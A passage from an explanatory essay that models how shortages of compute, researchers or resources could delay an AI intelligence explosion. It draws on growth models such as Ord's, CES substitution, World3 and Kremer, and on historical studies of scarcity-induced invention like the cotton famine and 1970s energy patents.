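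If r is below 1, an intelligence explosion does not occur while compute is fixed, and progress depends on compute growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models something like this. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The forecast assumes that the horizon's growth rate stays proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. A milestone three doublings away would then arrive a year later, and one six doublings away would arrive two years later. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing too.

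That is much harsher than Ord's equation, in which AI labour keeps progress going on a fixed stock of chips. The fixed ratio describes a period when people did nearly all the research, so it should be more accurate for a shortage that comes before the loop is strong than for one that comes after.

A shortage of computing power can also delay the use of software that research has already produced. Burtsev illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AI of roughly human breadth and that the supply grows at 25 per cent a year. If the supply is eight times what the human-level system needs when its software is ready, hardware delays neither system. If it is twice what that system needs, only superintelligence is delayed. If it is three-quarters of what that system needs, both are delayed. A moderate shortage might therefore delay superintelligence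 considerably without delaying human-level AI.

### When experiments also need compute

Ord's equation treats research as labour alone and leaves out the compute that experiments use. To describe how far extra labour can replace missing compute, economists often use a function that has constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or artificial), and γ sets the relative weight of K and L. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0 they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

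The table shows how much σ matters in an example with equal weights. It gives research effort relative to a laboratory with one unit of each input.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5, full compute | σ = 0.5, half compute | σ = 2, full compute | σ = 2, half compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.00 | No limit | No limit |

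If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can at most double research effort. Halving the compute halves this maximum, which returns research effort to its level before the AI researchers arrived. If σ is 2 and labour has grown a hundredfold, halving the compute reduces research effort by only about 5 per cent.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace plain labour with this function. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed compute requires λ to exceed β, as in Ord's equation. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

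They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and if the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one firm in one year. Headcounts come from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. Pay comes from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites.

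Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In their other version, where the relevant input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make the inputs perfect complements.

The two versions reach opposite results from the same data because they price experiments differently. One version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to researchers' pay. Laboratories bought so much more computing that its share of their costs rose, as happens when buyers can replace one thing with another. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive, even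 relative to pay. Laboratories still devoted a larger share of their spending to computing, as happens when buyers cannot do without something.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every firm in every year, and it is hard to estimate how well labour replaces an input that never varies. The baseline estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute in another way. That puts it below 1, where the ceiling appears, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks.

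The main question is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and might get better at it with more research. But they think the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

In the version based on near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute. If a shortage halved both, and laboratories trained smaller models as a result, the number of near-frontier experiments would not change. The harm would come from the models being smaller. A laboratory would lose experiments only if it cut research compute more than training compute, which it may be tempted to do when rivals are close to a release.

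People can also be the bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, with a calibrated elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute raises research to at most about 6 times what the staff could do alone. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times.

In the same model, a compute shortage could undo automation. Suppose that AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has enough compute to do nine times as much work as the human staff. If compute falls to a ninth of that level, AI labour only matches human labour. People then go back to some of the tasks they had handed over, and total research falls to a fifth of what it was. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training, so the full loss would probably be larger.

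### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They break the loop into three links and multiply them together, and progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. The first link is the return on research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth of research inputs. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it, but it must exceed 1/6.5 for the product to be above 1, hence the 15 per cent threshold.

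Their rough figure for the actual gain, 9 per cent a point, is below that threshold, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. They assumed that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but one estimate they list for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. If they had used that figure and changed nothing else, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and the gain would already exceed it. But if Claude had only doubled the output of Anthropic's staff instead of quadrupling it, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, below either threshold.

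A compute shortage could weaken the loop further. If experiments and AI labour are complements, each gain in capability adds less to research when there is too little compute to test the AI's ideas.

Cunningham and others at METR gave agents growing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their results levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, well before the returns on human labour did. This suggests that a laboratory could take compute away from agents already spending more than that and lose little, although the experiment tested only one task, with an easily measured goal.

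### How long each trip round the loop takes

The equations so far assume that improvements feed back immediately. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new model, train that model and put it to work. Ord calls this delay the "generation time" and shows that it changes the mathematics.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so A cannot reach infinity by then, however large the improvements are. For A to reach infinity in a finite time, generation times have to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into that time. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed in two years, and the digital researchers running on them then think twice as fast. The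 next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings complete by the end of the fourth year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can become arbitrarily close to zero. Agents can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while as AI replaced slow human steps, settle at a much higher but constant percentage rate, then level off near some limit. He stresses that this could still be dangerous, since even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

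Scarcity probably lengthens the generation time, since the same training run takes about twice as long on half as many chips. Suppose each generation doubles A and takes three months, roughly the length of a large training run now. A then grows 16-fold a year, but only fourfold if a shortage stretches each generation to six months. That is a longer delay than the 41 per cent in the basic equation, though laboratories could avoid part of it by training smaller models or improving existing ones after training.

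But a moderate shortage might have little effect if something other than compute, such as safety tests or slow human decisions, sets the generation time. Burtsev finds that beyond a certain point, extra research throughput cannot speed up the amplification unless the development cycle also gets shorter. If each small gain produces two more and the cycle takes six months, the gains can grow at most fourfold a year, however much the laboratory spends.

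### Computing overhang

A computing overhang is the stock of idle hardware that builds up while research is held back. It could result from restrictions on how laboratories use their chips, as well as from a shortage of ideas or researchers. Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain capability levels as one possible restriction on self-improving AI. If chip factories kept running during such a pause, research would resume with far more compute than it had before.

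In the earlier example of Ord's equation, if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues quote for the world's stock of AI chips, the blow-up comes after 2.3 years instead of 5. If all AI research then stops for three years at the outset while chips go on accumulating, it resumes with 36 times as much compute and goes six times as fast. The blow-up follows in about eight months instead of 2.3 years, so the three-year pause delays the explosion by only about 16 months.

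If chip production also stopped for those three years and then picked up where it had left off, the delay would be the full three years and the run-up would be no faster than before. An overhang requires research to be held back while hardware grows, so a general collapse would be unlikely to create one.

There may already be some compute overhang. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute today to run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's models. AI systems do not yet have that capability, and a delay in reaching it while data centres kept growing would make the eventual jump larger.

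An overhang does not always speed up progress. Extra chips help little if the generation time is already near its minimum or if the remaining work depends on human judgement. If r is below 1, the extra compute produces a burst of progress that then fades. Duplicated effort also reduces the benefit. With λ at 0.2 instead of 0.5, 36 times as much compute would only double the speed of research.

The reverse situation, in which good algorithms exist but there are too few chips to use them fully, is harder to bring about. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing. If compute later rose to 100, capability would jump to 10,000. A long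 chip shortage during which researchers kept finding better algorithms could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability. But Cunningham and colleagues doubt that researchers would find such algorithms during a shortage, because they would have no incentive to look for them and no way to test them.

A hardware overhang also depends on companies continuing to buy more chips. They buy chips to train models and serve customers, so if a pause stopped new models from appearing, sales of AI products might level off, and chip orders might too. The overhang would then be much smaller than growth at 3.3-fold a year implies, unless existing AI products alone were profitable enough to keep data centres expanding.

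## Models of long-run growth with limited resources

The equations for AI research take the supply of chips as given. In practice, that supply depends on the rest of the economy, which has limits of its own. Some models of whole economies and populations also contain a "singularity", which here means a finite date at which the equation reaches infinity. This happens under hyperbolic growth, when the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. (As Ord points out for AI, a real quantity could become enormous but not infinite.)

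The models disagree sharply about what scarcity does, mostly because they make different assumptions about where new technology comes from.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years and found that one equation fitted them well:

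N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the world's population and t is the year. In the equation, the population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining until then. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) made clear that von Foerster did not believe this would literally happen.

In most species, crowding slows population growth because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) describes their idea as a two-player game between humanity and nature. Von Foerster's group assumed that technology would keep up with the population's needs, as it had for two millennia, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren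 would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Because of this assumption, scarcity has no effect in their equation for population growth.

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

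World population stayed above the curve for three decades, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ on when population began to depart from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) to the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) to about 1993. The dates differ partly because the growth rate slowed well before the total fell below the curve. The growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay by the researcher David Roodman. But population was so far above the curve that it took another quarter of a century to fall below it.

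Population growth departed from the trend because birth rates fell as people became richer, not because of a shortage. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The trend had held for 2,000 years, but it broke within a decade of its discovery because people changed their behaviour in a way the equation did not allow for. This is a good reason to be cautious about any singularity predicted by extending a curve.

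### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the old trend in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population should produce more inventions that benefit everyone. Better technology then allows the same land to feed more people, and for most of history the population grew until income per person was back at subsistence. A simple version has three equations:

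Y = A P^α T^(1−α)

Y/P = constant

(dA/dt)/A = gP

Kremer's model of output, technology, population and land implies that the population's growth rate is gP/(1−α), where P is population, g is the rate at which each person adds to technology, and α (between 0 and 1) is the weight of labour in production. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which produces a hyperbolic curve. When Kremer fitted a more flexible version to population data up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

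Land is fixed in this model, but technology more than makes up for it. Losing land, however, would delay the singularity. If half the land became useless, the rest would support half as many people. The model assumes that hunger doesn't make people more inventive, so they would have half as many ideas, and the remaining time to the singularity would double.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. By about 1500, the regions with more land and people had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. But the pattern suggests that a collapse would slow invention more if it split the survivors into small groups that could not share ideas.

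### Cities that must keep innovating

*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) gives the clearest formal version of the claim that scarcity forces faster innovation. It starts from the finding that many properties of cities follow Y = Y₀N^β, where N is a city's population and Y₀ is a constant. For infrastructure such as roads, β is about 0.8, so larger cities need less per person. For wages, patents and research jobs, β is mostly between 1.1 and 1.3, so larger cities produce more per person. For new patents in the United States, β was measured at 1.27, which means a city twice as large produces 2.4 times as many.

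The next step is a budget. A city spends R a year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Whatever is left after maintenance pays for growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources, and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, the surplus per person keeps growing, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

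No city has the resources for that, so at some point growth must break down. The equation doesn't include a stock of resources that could run out, so a shortage has to be modelled as a change in its constants. Suppose that β is 1.2 and a city produces 10 per cent more than it needs for maintenance. If a shortage then reduces Y₀ by 20 per cent, output falls to 12 per cent below what maintenance requires. People leave or die, and the same feedback that drove the growth makes output fall even faster than the population, so the gap widens and the city collapses.

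A major innovation can postpone the singularity by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But the new cycle has its own singularity, which arrives sooner because the city is larger. The time until the singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β at 1.2 each doubling of the population shortens it by 13 per cent. Bettencourt and colleagues put this time at a few decades for a large city. If every cycle doubled the population, the city would need infinitely many innovations within about eight times the length of the first cycle.

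Bettencourt and colleagues write that major changes "must occur" to avoid a crisis, which makes innovation a condition for continued growth but doesn't show that it will happen. None of their equations relates the severity of a shortage to the chance of an invention, and the equations allow a city to collapse before an invention is made.

The study measures how invention varies only with population, and that result points the other way. Patents rise with population, so if the same relationship held as a city shrank, losing half its people would reduce its patents by about 59 per cent. This is a stretch, because the data compare different cities at the same time and don't follow any city through a decline. Still, the study gives more reason to expect a collapse to reduce invention than to increase it.

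Bettencourt and colleagues also test the cycles against the history of New York. The city's population went through periods of faster-than-exponential growth, separated by brief slowdowns, and the periods became shorter, as predicted. But New York survived, and a fair test would also include cities that needed an innovation and did not get one. Population figures alone also cannot show whether a shortage ended each period or an invention began the next. And unlike the world as a whole, a city can import food, fuel and people.

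Even if scarcity produced the required innovation, that innovation might be unrelated to AI. A city short of water needs reservoirs or desalination plants, and might take engineers away from computing to build them.

### When the whole economy feeds back on itself

Roodman, who did this work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied similar mathematics to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

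growth rate = s y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is gross world product, s is a constant and δ covers depreciation. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, so an economy that doubles in size tends to increase this part of its growth rate by 46 per cent. Starting from 2019, the fitted model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

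The random shocks can shift the date of an explosion by thousands of years. In 20 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. An epidemic or bad harvest that postpones one invention also postpones everything that would have followed from it.

If we ignore depreciation and further shocks, the time remaining until the singularity in this model is proportional to 1/y^B. Losing half of world output in 2019 would therefore have lengthened it from 28 years to roughly 41, and losing 90 per cent would have lengthened it to about 99. These delays are probably too long for a collapse that leaves knowledge intact, because in the model a damaged modern economy grows like an earlier economy of the same size. An economy that has lost its factories should recover much faster if people still know how to build them than if they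 have yet to invent them.

The model fits history well but has clear failures. Roodman estimated it on data up to each date and compared its predictions with what came next. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. The model does far worse with income per person. When Roodman fitted it to that series, the typical simulated path exploded by 6600 BCE.

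The acceleration is easier to understand in his version with several inputs. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles its labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, it can add four units of each input instead of one. Each input goes from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

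If technology instead improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size, as in economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, the economy settles into steady growth. So the singularity depends on the assumption that a larger economy makes technology improve faster.

Roodman then adds natural resources to his model. If their quantity is fixed, they slow growth but do not prevent the explosion, because better technology makes up for the limit. In another simulation, resources slowly renew while production depletes them. Early on, renewal outpaces depletion, and the growing stock brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output takes off, the economy consumes resources far faster than they recover, so the stock plunges and output falls with it to zero.

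Output collapses even though resources have little weight in the model. Output is proportional to R^0.1, where R is the stock of resources, so losing half of them reduces output by only 7 per cent, and losing 99.9 per cent reduces it by half. This weak dependence contributes to the collapse because output sets the rate of depletion and stays high while the stock shrinks. Nobody in the model raises prices, rations what is left or switches to something else, so depletion continues until both the stock and output reach zero.

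Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic, partly because people do respond to scarcity. He chose its values to illustrate what could happen and did not estimate them from data. The simulation shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years and then collapse without any change in the model's rules. It cannot be used to estimate how likely this outcome is, or whether an intelligence explosion would begin before the resources ran out.

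Since 1960 the feedback has been weaker, because higher output no longer leads to more people. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. Advanced AI could restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more computers and run more artificial workers on them. A shortage of chips or power would then limit the number of artificial workers, as a shortage of land limits population in Kremer's model, and would delay the explosion.

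### World3

World3 assumes the opposite, that limits are built into the system and technology may not overcome them in time. Donella Meadows and colleagues developed this computer model for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business leaders and officials. It tracks how population, food, industrial capital, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another.

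In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, growth ends because extracting resources takes up too much industrial capital. Extraction takes 5 per cent of that capital while at least 60 per cent of the original stock remains. The share rises to 10 per cent when half the stock remains, and to 50 per cent when 30 per cent remains. Industry then has less output to invest, and eventually cannot replace its machines as fast as they wear out. Farming and health services depend on industry, so they decline too, and the population falls later.

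In the standard run, resource scarcity does not make technology improve faster. Other runs add better technology as a separate assumption. Doubling the initial stock of resources makes growth last longer, but pollution then causes the collapse. A "comprehensive technology" run with recycling, pollution control and higher crop yields avoids an outright collapse, but output still declines because the new technologies take so much capital. This run comes closest to the idea that people will invent their way out of scarcity, but its technologies only make the decline less severe and do not speed up growth.

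Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared four of these runs with data on population, industrial output, food, pollution and other measures. The data were closest to the run with doubled resources and the comprehensive technology run, and farthest from a run in which societies deliberately limit their growth. In both of the closest runs, growth stops within a decade or two of the study, but only the run with doubled resources then ends in collapse. Herrington noted that the runs had not yet diverged much, so the data could not show which one the world was following.

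Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, instead adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data more closely. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with some peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run, but they kept the equations that produce the collapse. They also caution that the recalibration is valid only for the period of growth, because a collapse would rearrange the relationships between the parts of the economy.

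Both studies mostly test how well World3 describes growth, which many other models also describe well. World3's distinctive prediction is the decline, and the studies' data contain almost none of it.

The main objection came from the economist William Nordhaus, who complained in a 1973 review that an earlier model from the same line of work had no technological progress, no discovery of new resources and no prices to encourage people to replace scarce materials with plentiful ones. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, made a related point about World3. When the group added small but continuous improvements in resource supply and pollution control, the model no longer collapsed. That result assumes the improvements will keep coming, so both sides assumed the future of technology rather than deriving it from their models.

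World3 also treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock. A shortage of one material that chipmakers need could delay AI research long before the total ran low, while a general shortage might not slow it if governments gave data centres priority. If a general decline began in the 2020s or 2030s, it could coincide with the run-up to an intelligence explosion.

### Rising costs and fewer researchers

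The anthropologist Joseph Tainter explains why a society might fail to produce the innovations it needs. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, armies and infrastructure that all take energy to maintain. They try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each further increase in complexity takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society has little in reserve, and a drought or invasion that it would once have survived can make it collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid, significant loss of complexity.

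Research may follow the same pattern. Tainter later studied American patents with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo and found that patents per inventor fell by more than 20 per cent between 1974 and 2005. Patents are a crude measure, since one may be worth far more than another. But if major innovations have to come ever more often and each takes more effort, a growing society has to devote an increasing share of its resources to research, and a shortage would make that harder.

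Over longer periods, the evidence for diminishing returns is weaker. Roodman finds no clear trend over the past 12,000 years in how hard ideas are to find, although they may have become harder to find in the past 50. Tainter allows that a new source of energy can offset diminishing returns, as fossil fuels did. His theory is also hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity, and it doesn't predict when a collapse would happen.

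Charles Jones, whose growth equation Ord adapted to AI, considers another threat in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), a population that keeps shrinking. In his version the researchers are people, so their number falls along with the population. If it declines at a constant rate η, and technology is currently improving at a rate g, the final level of technology relative to today's is

(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

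where λ and β mean the same as in Ord's equation. The result is finite. Technology keeps improving, but by less and less, and never passes a ceiling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

The ceiling can be low. Suppose, for example, that λ is 1, β is 3 (close to the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy) and technology is improving at 1 per cent a year.

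| Yearly decline in researchers | Final technology, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 3.1 times |
| 0.5 per cent | 1.9 times |
| 1 per cent | 1.6 times |

If an intelligence explosion required technology twice as advanced as today's, a constant number of researchers would reach that level in about 233 years. If the number of researchers fell by 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 266 years, and if it fell by 0.5 per cent a year, they would never reach it. A small difference in the rate of decline can therefore determine whether an intelligence explosion is delayed or prevented, as it did for shrinking compute.

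Jones's mechanism probably acts too slowly to prevent an explosion in the next few decades, because world population is still growing and countries can put a larger share of their people into research. The mechanism would matter more after a collapse that left each generation smaller than the last, because the survivors might run out of researchers before they rebuilt what they had lost.

Jones notes that AI could keep producing new ideas even with fewer people. But this helps only if AI can take over enough of the research before the decline in people or resources makes such AI impossible to build. Once it has done so, the supply of researchers depends on factories and power stations instead of births. That supply could grow much faster than any human population, but it could also shrink much faster if chips or power ran short.

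## Historical studies of shortages and invention

World3 and its critics made opposite assumptions about how technology responds to scarcity. Economists have since tried to measure the response, using wars, export limits and price rises that made an input hard to get. The saying that necessity is the mother of invention covers three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Scarcity redirects invention towards saving the missing input or using something else.
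- Scarcity raises the total amount of invention.
- The new inventions make up for the missing input, so that output is at least as high as it would have been without the shortage.

The evidence for redirection is good. There is much less for a higher total, and very little for a full recovery of output.

### When scarcity makes invention pay

The theory of induced innovation goes back to *The Theory of Wages* (1932), by the British economist John Hicks. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) describes two historical versions of the idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American workers were scarcer. Robert Allen similarly argues that high wages in eighteenth-century Britain made it profitable to use new spinning machines. These machines spread much more slowly in France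 and India, where wages were low.

In 1960, the economist W. E. G. Salter found a gap in Hicks's reasoning. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a pound saved on cotton is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. High wages alone therefore give a firm no reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular.

Later theories focus instead on which inventions would earn the most. In Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model, the scarcity of an input has two opposing effects. Goods made with the input become more expensive, which makes it more profitable to improve their production. But because there is less of the input, fewer people buy machines designed for it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is larger. Inventors concentrate on getting more out of the scarce input if σ is below 1, and on its more plentiful replacement if σ is above 1.

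Acemoglu's 2010 paper asks whether scarcity leads to more advanced technology overall. Let G(L, θ) be what an economy produces with labour L and technology θ, where a higher θ is more advanced. The answer depends on the sign of

∂²G/∂L∂θ

This derivative measures how better technology changes the value of an extra worker or, equivalently, how an extra worker changes the value of better technology. A labour shortage encourages advances if the derivative is negative, which makes technology "strongly labour saving", and discourages them if it is positive, which makes technology "strongly labour complementary". For example, when welders are scarce, a robot that replaces a welder becomes more valuable, but a better welding torch becomes less valuable because fewer people can use it.

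Many standard growth models are of the second kind. In the common Cobb–Douglas form, output is H(θ)L^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, halving the workforce reduces the payoff to a given improvement by 29 per cent. Models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to be of the first kind. In one of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage cuts employment by nearly half, and the technology variable, which shifts tasks from labour to capital, rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

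More advanced technology still need not mean more output. If firms were already using the technologies that gave the most output after costs, switching earlier to the ones that scarcity later forced on them would not have been an improvement. Scarcity can help only if there was too little invention beforehand, as there may be when inventors capture only part of the benefit of their work. Even then, the gain has to exceed the direct loss from having fewer workers.

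### How shortages redirect invention

The American Civil War provides an unusually clean test of how a shortage affects invention. Britain's cotton mills imported all their raw cotton, and in 1860 they bought 77 per cent of it from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the war began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirty, had short fibres and held its seeds so tightly that the available machines often damaged it.

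*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) uses this shock to test the theory. The figures here come from its 2014 draft, which covers British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning fibres. The three categories that mattered most for Indian cotton were machines for removing seeds (gins), opening up the compressed fibres, and removing dirt (carding machines). They accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents before the war, and their share rose above 15 per cent during it.

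Patents in these three categories roughly tripled relative to the others. To check whether this was due to chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed as large an increase. Patents whose owners later paid to renew them rose by at least as much, although that result is less certain because fewer patents were renewed.

Inventors made simple changes first. Patents for removing dirt in carding machines rose early, while gin patents, which often described entirely new machines, peaked in 1863 and 1864. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow had apparently made no gins before the war but went through four designs in about four years. Inventors also had reason to expect the change to last, because many people doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. A shortage that everyone expected to end in six months might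 have produced a weaker response.

The oil crises of the 1970s offer a second test. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices strongly encouraged energy-related inventions. According to *Promoting Clean Energy Innovation* (Popp, 2019), which summarises this result, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices leads in the long term to 3.5 per cent more patents in 11 alternative-energy and energy-saving technologies, with an average lag of 3.71 years.

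Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* reports that annual solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 367 in 1977, then fell to 208 by 1981, the year energy prices peaked. Popp attributes such early declines partly to diminishing returns, as the easiest improvements were running out. Some of the first patents may also have described ideas that inventors already had but that made no commercial sense while energy was cheap. Popp found that in an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge affected patenting about twice as much as changes in price did.

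A shortage of workers can have a similar effect. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compare countries whose populations aged at different speeds. Ageing reduces the number of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Countries that aged faster installed more industrial robots and patented more automation technology, and ageing accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from the birth rates of earlier decades, which robots could not have influenced. Countries still differ in many other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of a shortage less well than the cotton blockade does.

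### Whether the total amount of invention rises

Hanlon's evidence that the shortage increased total invention is suggestive but incomplete. Total patents for preparing and spinning fibres rose during the war, while patents for weaving, finishing cloth and other technologies did not. If those other patents would have stayed level without the war, the shortage added some invention. But if they would have risen, as they might have, some of the work on Indian cotton came from inventors who would otherwise have worked on other technologies.

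Popp's study measures energy patents as a share of all patents. This removes the effect of changes in patent law or in firms' willingness to patent, but it also means the study cannot show whether energy prices changed the total amount of invention. According to Popp's draft, successful patent applications by Americans fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985. Expensive energy may not have caused the decline, but the surge in energy patents was clearly too small to offset it.

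Some studies find that higher energy prices redirect invention without necessarily increasing it. Popp describes research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on the car industry, in which a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices was associated with about 10 per cent more patents on low-emission technology and 7 per cent fewer on fossil-fuel technology. At those rates, a firm with 100 patents of the first type and 200 of the second would gain 10 and lose 14, a net loss of four. In a 1999 study of air conditioners and other appliances, Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found that energy prices affected the direction of innovation for several products but not its overall rate.

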